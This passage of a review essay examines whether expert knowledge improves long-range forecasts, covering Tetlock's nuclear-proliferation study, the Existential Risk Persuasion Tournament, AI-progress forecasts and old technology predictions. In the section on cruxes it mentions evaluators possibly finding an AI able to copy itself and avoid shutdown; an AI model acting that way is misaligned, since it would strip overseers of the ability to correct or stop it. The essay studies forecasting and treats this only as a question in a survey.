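There is a further problem with treating the 25-year scores as a measure of 25-year foresight. The forecasts were cumulative, so a 25-year forecast also covered the first few years. Pakistan's 1998 tests came only a year after the 1997 forecasts, but they counted as a success for anyone who had given Pakistan a high probability over 25 years. Across the two rounds, forecasters faced five cases in which a country on the list went nuclear within 25 years:

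| Country | Forecast made in | First qualifying test | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1988 | 1998 | about 10 |
| Pakistan | 1988 | 1998 | about 10 |
| Pakistan | 1997 | 1998 | about 1 |
| North Korea | 1988 | 2006 | about 18 |
| North Korea | 1997 | 2006 | about 9 |

Only the 1988 forecasts for North Korea required foreseeing a new nuclear power much more than ten years ahead, and only four specialists made them. By contrast, four of the nine border changes came after the tenth year, including South Sudan's independence in 2011. The border forecasters therefore faced a harder test of long-range foresight, which may partly explain why their accuracy fell faster.

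The countries that stayed non-nuclear are better evidence that the proliferation specialists could forecast far ahead, since those forecasts had to hold for the full 25 years. Specialists gave Taiwan a 1% chance of going nuclear and Saudi Arabia 6%, compared with 7% and 14% from generalists. The differences are modest, but the specialists were closer to the outcome for most of the countries that seemed to have a reason to build a bomb.

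### Why knowledge helped on one topic

Poast suggests in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* (2023) that nuclear proliferation is technical enough for a well-informed outsider to miss or misread important facts. Someone who follows Iran's nuclear programme in the news may not realise how hard it is to build a weapon, and so overestimate how many countries will succeed. Border disputes require less technical knowledge, so outsiders can judge them about as well as specialists.

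If Poast is right, technical knowledge improved these long-range forecasts. But the specialists' advantage could also have come from knowing more about politics. Etel Solingen, a political scientist who also commented on the study, thinks the generalists assumed that any threatened country able to build a bomb eventually would. Specialists knew that domestic politics, alliances and sanctions often prevent it. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that many states could build the bomb "but powerful forces deter them", and named South Asia and North Korea as the places where those forces were likely to fail.

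Both accounts explain why generalists overestimated the risk from countries such as Taiwan and Saudi Arabia, but don't fully explain why they underestimated it for India, Pakistan and North Korea, which all had obvious reasons to feel threatened. The specialists may have known which countries had advanced weapons programmes.

Tetlock and colleagues suspect that the answers to a few questions could reproduce most of the specialists' forecasts. The questions are whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, whether an alliance or treaty could reassure it, and whether sanctions, military strikes or economic help could make it give up the programme. The first question is about a present fact, and a mistake about it would be a premise error in any forecast about that country. The list leaves out most of what a proliferation specialist learns, such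 as the exact design of a centrifuge. Nobody has tested whether the short list works as well as the specialists did.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman argues that specialist knowledge is most valuable when causes are moderately regular, because everyone gets the answer right when they are very regular and nobody does when they are very irregular. A former prediction-market trader, discussing Open Philanthropy's review *How feasible is long range forecasting*, similarly points out that we can be almost certain the Sun will exist in ten years but have no idea how a coin tossed then will land.

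Some outcomes may be easier to forecast at longer horizons, such as the temperature of a cooling cup of coffee. In *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, Treisman (2014) found that economic development is associated with more democratic government, but mostly over 10 to 20 years. In the short run, fast growth helps a dictator stay in power. Higher income tends to bring democracy only after the dictator leaves, and it is hard to predict when that will happen. A forecaster who understands this could predict a country's form of government more accurately twenty years ahead than one year ahead.

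### Forecasts of nuclear war

In 1997, the participants also gave the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Their average answers were:

| Horizon | Proliferation specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022, so specialists averaged a Brier score of about 0.01 and generalists about 0.06 on the 10- and 25-year questions together. These scores are weak evidence of skill, because when an event doesn't happen, whoever gave it the lowest probability gets the best score. Anyone who had called nuclear war impossible would have scored a perfect zero.

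Even if we trust the specialists' better record, it can't reduce our uncertainty about the risk up to 2097, because the specialists and generalists gave nearly the same 50- and 100-year figures. If the specialists had said 15% for the century and the generalists 50%, the record would be a reason to lean towards 15%.

The agreement may not be as real as it looks. If the yearly risk stays constant, a probability f for one period implies a probability over n such periods of

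1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the risk is constant over time, the specialists' 11% risk over 25 years implies about 37% over a century, close to the 40% they gave. The generalists' 18% implies about 55%, well above the 42% they gave. These figures are rough because they are calculated from group averages and the risk may not be constant. But the generalists may have agreed with the specialists about the century only because they raised their own 25-year estimate too little for the longer period. On the proliferation and border questions too, most people who gave a five-year risk of 10% or more raised it too little for the longer periods.

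Forecasters still disagreed widely about the long run, and their forecasts reflected their views about nuclear deterrence, the idea that fear of retaliation prevents nuclear attacks. The more robust participants rated deterrence, the less likely they tended to think nuclear war was. The correlation was −0.55 for ten-year forecasts and −0.77 for 100-year forecasts, so views about deterrence accounted for 30% of the variance at ten years and 59% at a hundred. People probably relied more on their general beliefs because they had so few facts about the 2090s. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a later tournament, describes its long-range forecasts as more like opinion polls than predictions.

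A single nuclear war would have reversed the ranking of specialists and generalists. If someone had used a nuclear weapon in 2005, a forecaster who had given a ten-year probability of 5% would have scored (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90, and one who had said 13% would have scored 0.76 (lower scores are better). Tetlock and colleagues calculate that specialists would have averaged 0.85 and generalists 0.73 over the 10- and 25-year questions together. If the war had come between 2007 and 2022, the specialists' ten-year forecasts would still have scored well, and their overall average would have been only slightly worse than the generalists', at 0.40 compared with 0.37.

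The Brier score also does little to discourage forecasters from dismissing a possible catastrophe. If the war happens, a forecast of 0.1% scores almost 1.00, not much worse than the 0.90 for a forecast of 5%. For such questions, Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring, in which the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under that rule, the 5% forecast scores 3.0 and the 0.1% forecast scores 6.9. The large penalty for missing a disaster gives long-range forecasters a reason to take small probabilities seriously.

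### Sceptics and moderates

People's prior beliefs partly determine whether the 25-year test should change their minds. Tetlock and colleagues describe two camps. Radical sceptics think that small accidents send history in unpredictable directions, so nobody can forecast politics usefully beyond a few years and any apparent success is luck. Moderates, whom the paper calls meliorists, expect only some subjects to stay predictable for decades.

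Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare, extreme events, is a prominent sceptic. He and several colleagues accused the superforecasting researchers of presenting tournaments as a way to assess such events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) denied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that this had ever been the aim. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) replied in *The Probability Conflation* that expert judgment fails to reflect the risk of extreme events and that tournaments don't fit the methods used to assess it.

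Part of their argument is that equally probable disasters can differ greatly in expected damage. If two wars each have a 1% chance of happening, and one would kill a million people and the other a billion, the expected deaths are 10,000 and 10 million. A tournament that scores only whether a war happened would reward the same forecast for both. This is a good reason not to rely on tournament scores when preparing for catastrophes, but a weaker argument against the proliferation result, because whether a country has tested a nuclear weapon is a yes-or-no question.

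The specialists' advantage extends beyond easy countries such as Sweden, which almost anyone could have seen was unlikely to build a bomb. They also beat generalists when the researchers counted only the three countries that went nuclear, and when they added Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya to the list. These results matter because sceptics can also object that the questions were too easy. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects in which change was uncommon but not extremely rare, and they admit that the period was placid.

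Slightly different historical events could have changed the results. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, and the specialists' lead over generalists grew slightly because they had given Iran a higher probability. When the researchers assumed that the weapons then spread to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, the lead shrank but did not disappear. The proliferation result is therefore less sensitive to such changes than the one for nuclear war.

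They also fitted a curve to the scores to estimate accuracy beyond 25 years. In this projection, border forecasts become no better than answering 50% to every question at a horizon of a little over fifty years, while proliferation specialists still beat that baseline at a hundred. The projection deserves little weight because it rests on only three horizons and because answering 50% is a very poor strategy for rare events. Always forecasting no change would have scored 0.12 on proliferation over 25 years, less than half the 0.25 for answering 50%.

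To make the dispute easier to settle, Tetlock and colleagues propose that sceptics and moderates state in advance how large an advantage they expect specialists to have over generalists. They measure this advantage as an effect size, the average difference between the two groups' scores divided by how much that difference typically varies from question to question. The effect size for proliferation was 0.40. In their hypothetical example, sceptics predict an effect of zero beyond five years, give or take 0.1, and moderates predict 0.20, give or take 0.15. If these predictions followed bell curves, a result of 0.40 would be about 800 times as probable on the moderates' view as on the sceptics'.

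That figure is not decisive, because the two camps did not both make their predictions before seeing the data and did not agree on a fair selection of topics. Specialists also did no better than generalists on borders. The researchers suggest a tournament from 2024 to 2049 in which each camp chooses questions that it expects the other to find difficult.

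## The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity

The 25-year test involved fewer than fifty people and only two topics. The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a larger study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the same people forecast both the next few years and the rest of the century. Researchers can therefore check whether people who forecast the near future accurately make different long-range forecasts from those who don't.

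From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists gave probabilities for events involving AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the results, counts 59 questions. The institute counts 172, probably because many questions covered several dates. The earliest questions closed in 2024, and the last will close in 2100.

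Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. Later, each superforecaster group merged with a specialist group for another round of argument, and everyone could revise their answers. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on the questions closing in 2024 and 2030. Because a prize for accuracy about 2100 would come too late to motivate anyone, the organisers also tried bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and predicting other participants' answers well.

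The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports median answers that were far apart. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

| By 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, measured in percentage points. People who gave high estimates for one threat also tended to give high estimates for the others. A worrying fact about viruses is no reason to expect a nuclear war, so people's answers probably reflected their general outlook as well as their knowledge of each threat.

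Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely narrowed the gap, even though participants could earn money by persuading each other.

The specialists were not typical of their professions. About 42% had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that gives these threats high priority, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half the specialists also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The 6% figure for extinction may partly reflect who was willing to spend months on the subject. This selection matters less for comparing people's accuracy with their beliefs, because that only requires the same people to answer both kinds of question.

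### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, all of them short-range. They covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the scores.

Superforecasters and specialists answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. On a bell curve, a gain of that size would move a person from the middle to about the 57th percentile. This fits the earlier finding that health professionals and trained forecasters do about equally well on medical questions.

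A sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. The Good Judgment Project had too few badly informed people to show how much basic knowledge matters, and this gap suggests that it matters a lot. But the public also had less practice at forecasting and probably less interest in the questions, so knowledge can't explain the whole gap.

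Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the most and least accurate groups.

Individual participants still failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". The median forecast may have done slightly better than "no change", but it didn't beat the trend rule. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. However, the rules' success can't be used to judge the risk of extinction, for the same reason that the nuclear-war scores in the 25-year test were weak evidence of skill.

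### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology

Both groups made large mistakes, with forecasts that were too low on some subjects and too high on others. They underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

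| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each result as a yes-or-no event, these probabilities give the superforecasters an average Brier score of 0.82 and the specialists 0.58 (lower is better). Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

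Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, but the superforecasters came closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists.

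The specialists and superforecasters were nearly tied in overall accuracy, but the results differed by subject. The specialists expected faster technical change than the superforecasters did on all these questions, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts could reflect real knowledge of AI, or an optimism about technology that happened to be right for AI. The second explanation seems a little less likely, because it requires AI specialists and climate specialists to share the same optimism.

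Forecasters' record on AI questions is more relevant to a long-range question about AI than their overall score. It also matters most for forecasts of extinction, because superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, compared with 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered diseases.

The specialists' forecasts gave each of the four AI results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters' did. If the results were independent, the specialists' forecasts would make all four together about 65 times as probable. But all four depend on language models improving quickly, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than a single result. They also support the specialists' view of how fast AI improves, which is separate from their view of how dangerous it is. Cleo Nardo argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) that even people who have forecast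 AI's technical progress very well have done worse at forecasting the politics around it. The risk from AI over the rest of the century depends on both the technical progress and the politics.

### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The institute also found that people who did well on the 38 questions didn't lean towards any particular view of the long-term risks. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

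This result doesn't help a reader use short-range records to choose between 1% and 6%. Short-range skill may still carry over to long-range forecasts, but the study couldn't test this. Nobody knows what will have happened by 2100, so it compared short-range accuracy with long-range beliefs. A test would have to compare short-range accuracy with accuracy on longer-range forecasts, as Tetlock did for political forecasts up to five years ahead.

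Skill at short-range forecasting could carry over to long-range forecasts even though accurate forecasters disagree with each other. Suppose that the true chance of a disaster is 4%, that good short-range forecasters answer 3% or 5%, and that bad ones answer 0% or 8%. Both groups average 4%, so accuracy doesn't correlate with the size of the estimate, but the bad forecasters' answers are four times as far from the truth. Comparing the groups' averages or medians would not reveal this difference. Skill might also help on other distant questions, such as those closing in 2050, without helping on extinction.

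This defence is limited because good and bad short-range forecasters who give the same distribution of answers to a question will get the same average score on it, whatever happens. Short-range skill can therefore improve accuracy on the extinction question only if skilled forecasters' answers differ from other people's in a way the correlation doesn't measure, such as clustering nearer the truth.

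The study could also have missed a weak link. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the study would probably have missed a true correlation of 0.1. A score based on 38 questions also depends a good deal on luck, especially when several questions depend on the same trend, and this pulls the correlation towards zero. The long-range estimates may be noisy too. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimated risk of extinction by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute, commenting on the tournament's announcement, thought that participants were less sensitive to wording than the public. Even so, the study would probably have detected a strong link between accuracy and beliefs.

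Participants' beliefs about risk correlated with their ability to predict other participants' answers, but not with their accuracy about events. Those who predicted others' answers best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Like reciprocal scoring, this ability measures agreement with other people, so the correlation is only weak evidence for the low estimates.

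Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. This is plausible, but a more charitable explanation is that someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it far exceeds human abilities has no reason to make unusual forecasts about the next two years.

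### Looking for questions that would change minds

Even if short-range accuracy can't settle the dispute, the right near-term questions might. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all specialists, referred by the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

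At the start, the median worried participant put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of humanity. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Lack of effort doesn't explain the remaining gap, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Each side could also summarise the other's arguments well. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to the risk.

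The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. A crux has to be able to move a person in both directions. In an example from the report, a worried person thinks the risk is 25% and gives a 20% chance that the answer to some question will be yes. A yes would lower the person's estimate to 6.2% and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The two possibilities average out at the present estimate:

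0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A sceptic who starts at 1% might find a different question with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would raise the sceptic's estimate to 3.37%, and a no would lower it to 0.41%. At least half the participants on each side found a question about this informative. Rosenberg and colleagues rate such questions as only 5% to 10% as useful as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

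One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement between the two sides was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find an AI with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a demonstration would move them. If several more years passed without one, the worried participants would become less concerned. But for a typical pair of participants, learning the answer should narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

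Progress in many AI abilities and the near-term economic effects of AI were poor cruxes, although people often argue about them. This helps explain the near-zero correlations in the tournament. If the results of language-model tests wouldn't change either side's view of 2100, there is little reason to expect the people who predicted those results well to favor one side.

The two groups disagreed about the more distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the worried participants' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and worried participants from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent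 species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Both observations are roughly true, so a reader can't choose between them by checking present facts. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with medians of 30% and 40% for severe harm from AI.

These findings come from only 22 people, and someone may yet think of a better question.

### What the 2030 questions can test

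The next large set of tournament questions closes in 2030. They cover global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, the share of electricity from solar and wind, spending on computer research, employment, pandemics and the use of nuclear weapons. The results will show whether the forecasters who were accurate up to 2025 were also accurate eight years ahead, and whether those who were accurate at eight years hold different views about 2100.

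Eight years is longer than any question in Tetlock's main study covered, but still too short for a long-range forecast. The organisers plan to compare both sets of scores with accuracy in 2050, which would directly test whether short-range skill predicts accuracy on 28-year forecasts.

Some answers would be much more informative than others. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If it happens, specialists will have given the outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters did. If it doesn't, superforecasters will have given the outcome only 1.09 times the probability that specialists did (99% against 91%), which is almost no evidence in favor of either group.

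Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much to trust a side's forecasts for 2100 if it turns out to be right about AI in 2030. Their results suggest not very much, unless that side was right about one of the few questions that both sides consider relevant.

### A later panel on AI

More short-range results on AI have come out since. In 2025 the institute began *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), by panel member Benjamin Todd, compares some of the panel's forecasts with what happened.

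| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most of the panel: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
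| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most of the panel: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's own forecasts on the first two tests were higher than most of the panel's. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most and that experts did better. Experts also did better than superforecasters on AI in the 2022 tournament.

His comparison is more likely to find underestimates than overestimates. In October 2026, a forecast of the level AI would reach by the end of the year could already be proved too low, but not yet too high. This doesn't explain the errors on the two tests, where AI beat the forecasts by wide margins. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by then. Some forecasters also predicted the tests better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts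 in a separate survey were mostly close for that year.

The worst forecasting errors were in mathematics. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 leading forecasters still gave only a 5% chance of a solution that year. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the problems in September. Alexander thinks AI is unusual in that normally reliable forecasting methods fail there, though he reports that some experts see no special problem.

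Superforecasters have since revised their views on AI more than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a scale of technological importance where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Over nine months, superforecasters' average expectation for AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 on this scale, while experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert.

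In 2022 the superforecasters were the more doubtful group about AI progress, so on some questions the two groups have switched positions in less than four years. The size of the change is hard to measure because the tournament and the panel asked different questions of partly different people. But the superforecasters' 2022 answers about AI progress probably no longer reflect the views of many people with good forecasting records.

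## Scoring the technology forecasts of the past

Nobody can score the 2022 tournament's 28-year forecasts until 2050, but forecasts from the 1960s and 1990s have already reached their dates. Several researchers have counted how many old technology forecasts came true, though most recorded nothing about what the forecasters knew. Luu examined this, and makes the most direct case that technical detail matters.

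### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. The highest-rated included the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The lowest-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

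Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, and no other field did better than about 50%. He explains that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967 and continued to. Kahn and Wiener wrote the forecasts in all nine fields, so the gap probably has more to do with how steadily each field changed than with how much they knew about it, though nobody tested whether they understood computing better than medicine.

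In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) worked out how confident Kahn and Wiener had been in their forecasts. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the claims on their list. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations at even odds, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. They must therefore have put the 100 innovations on their main list above 83%. Someone who gave each of those 100 a probability of 90% and got 45 right would have a Brier score of 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

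Andy Hines, who runs a graduate programme in foresight at the University of Houston, also graded the list and reached a similar figure. He judged that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and that another 25% came close. Counting those as correct would have raised the total to 74%.

### Two defence collections

The US Defense Department paid for a much larger collection. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts at the Tauri Group, a consulting firm, first checked 310 forecasts. For a 2012 extension, they extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. They found 2,092 specific enough to assess and verified 1,055.

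*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared nine attributes of forecasts, including the field and the method, and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a numerical trend, gave the most accurate forecasts overall, but the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen at all. Fye and colleagues conclude that expert judgment is best for predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods for predicting when.

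The forecasts in *The Year 2000* were most accurate on computers, and in this set too, forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. About 38% or 39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those looking eleven years or more ahead.

If experts' knowledge explains their success, it helped them recognise what was possible more than it helped them predict when it would happen. The forum post *Futurism's Track Record*, based on wide but unsystematic reading of old predictions, similarly suggests that past futurists judged technical feasibility fairly well, but not which products would sell or how they would change society. According to the post, they also tended to expect things too soon, whereas Fye and colleagues found that predicted events were as likely to arrive early as late.

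Open Philanthropy commissioned Carie Mullins, one of the Tauri researchers, to do a follow-up study of only long-range forecasts. Mullins registered the plan in advance and completed the study in 2018, but interpreted every forecast as a claim that some event would first happen in about a certain year. Many forecasts don't fit that form, such as one from 1983 that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not account for a significant number of farms by 2000. If that forecast was right, there was no event whose year could be checked. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, but thinks it could be useful to grade the forecasts again by other methods.

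Military forecasts did far better in a study by two officials at the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti took 81 forecasts made in the 1990s for 2020, from sources including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world as a tested system, a product on sale or equipment in use, and they could give partial credit.

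The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about physical things, such as guns and vehicles, averaged 0.65. By a more generous measure, 89% of the forecasts pointed towards research that had made significant progress and still attracted investment. That figure is the least convincing, since armies may fund a line of research partly because someone forecast that it would matter.

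The 0.76 may also be too high. One forecast on the list is that laser weapons will not be available on aircraft or ground vehicles, and another is that an aircraft's laser will be able to destroy enemy aircraft. At least one was likely to be right. The list has a similar pair about electromagnetic guns.

Kott and Perconti say a more serious limitation is that they didn't count important technologies that nobody forecast. An author can have a good hit rate and still miss the most important development. Luu notes that in 1983 the physicist Gerard O'Neill named six fields in which he thought the United States had to compete to keep its economic lead. They included magnetic flight and family aircraft, but not software.

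### Why the hit rates disagree

The three collections with usable results give very different answers for long horizons, partly because the researchers counted different things as success.

| Collection | Horizon | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 33 years | Panel's average rating was at least "good" | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | Event happened within 30% of the horizon either side of the date | 14% |
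| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 years | Technology existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Suppose someone in 1997 forecast a technology for 2020 and it arrived in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success, because the technology existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because they allow an error of 30% of the forecast horizon. That is about seven years for a 23-year horizon, so the technology would have to arrive between 2013 and 2027.

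A hit rate also depends on how many of the forecasts were easy. Kott and Perconti mention a 1981 exercise in which forecasters predicted that nine of 18 scenarios for mental health care would happen within thirty years and the other nine would not. They were right about 13 of the 18, or 72%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because someone tossing a coin for each scenario would do at least as well about 5% of the time.

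### What the collections can't show about knowledge

Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy lists the defects that make collections of past technology forecasts hard to learn from. Several matter especially when judging whether well-informed forecasters did better.

Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. One, from 1964, was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody kept the right statistics. These problems could bias the results, because the count excludes ignorant authors who write vaguely but includes knowledgeable ones who commit to a number.

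Few forecasters gave probabilities, so someone who knew enough to doubt a technology and thought it had an even chance gets the same score as an enthusiast who was certain of it. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, changing "it is possible, if research goes well" into a plain assertion that the technology would exist.

The collections also lack a convincing baseline, such as a poll of educated people from the time or a simple extension of the trend. The Tauri analysts compared their forecasts with random guesses, but Open Philanthropy doesn't find that comparison convincing.

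The forecasters were also not assigned methods at random. A forecaster can extend a numerical trend only if somebody has measured one, and the technologies with good measurements may also be the ones that change most regularly. The apparent advantage of quantitative methods could therefore come partly from the choice of subject. The original forecasters also had weak incentives to be accurate, since few had reason to expect anyone to check their work.

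The most important gap for the engineer is that nobody counted the forecasters' mistakes about the technology of their own time. Regrading the forecasts in these collections, however carefully, therefore can't show whether people who made fewer such mistakes forecast better.

### Luu's futurists

Luu checked which predictions came true and also read what the forecasters wrote about their subjects. Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people for their successes or failures. Many of them had made predictions that were too vague or too far ahead to score properly. Of the three with enough checkable predictions, Kurzweil got 7% right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Dixon 10%.

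Luu thinks the forecasters failed largely because they had a "cocktail party" understanding of their subjects. They also applied one or two big ideas to everything and seldom studied their own mistakes.

For comparison, Luu chose some people who had done better. Steve Yegge, a programmer who worked at Amazon and Google, made nine predictions about computing in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years, and Luu gave him 4.5 out of 9. Luu also admired Microsoft's internal memos from the 1990s, which became public through a court case. The writers expected the web browser to become a platform for other software, as Windows was, and saw how Microsoft could lose control of the internet as a result. The memos gave too few dates to score, but Luu thought their forecasts were at least as good as Yegge's.

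These people knew their field in detail. In a story Luu retells, Bill Gates read a long technical specification overnight, wrote notes on every page and then asked whether the date functions in two Microsoft products would work the same way. The futurists, by contrast, often misused technical terms in their own predictions.

### What chip engineers already knew

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In Luu's best example, many futurists took it to mean that computers would double in speed every 18 months.

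Shrinking transistors had made chips faster for decades, thanks to a pattern called Dennard scaling. As a transistor got smaller, the power it used fell in proportion to its area, so engineers could fit more transistors on a chip and switch them faster without overheating it.

By the late 1990s, engineers expected that computers would soon no longer speed up as they had before, even if transistors kept shrinking. They thought the wires between transistors would become the main limit on speed, because signals take time to travel along them. Luu, who followed the industry's plans at the time, recalls that undergraduate courses taught this.

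To an outsider, chips seemed to be improving faster than ever. Companies competed to beat the industry's published roadmap of expected progress, but engineers understood that the methods they used to beat it couldn't work for long. Kurzweil looked only at the curve. He included one data point from before silicon chips, which belonged to a different trend, and the curve that best fitted all the points bent upwards. He concluded that the growth rate was increasing.

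Dixon expected the power of a personal computer to double every 18 months until at least 2018. At that rate, a personal computer in 2018 would be about 10,000 times as powerful as one in 1998. If the doubling time had instead lengthened to three years in 2004, it would be only about 400 times as powerful.

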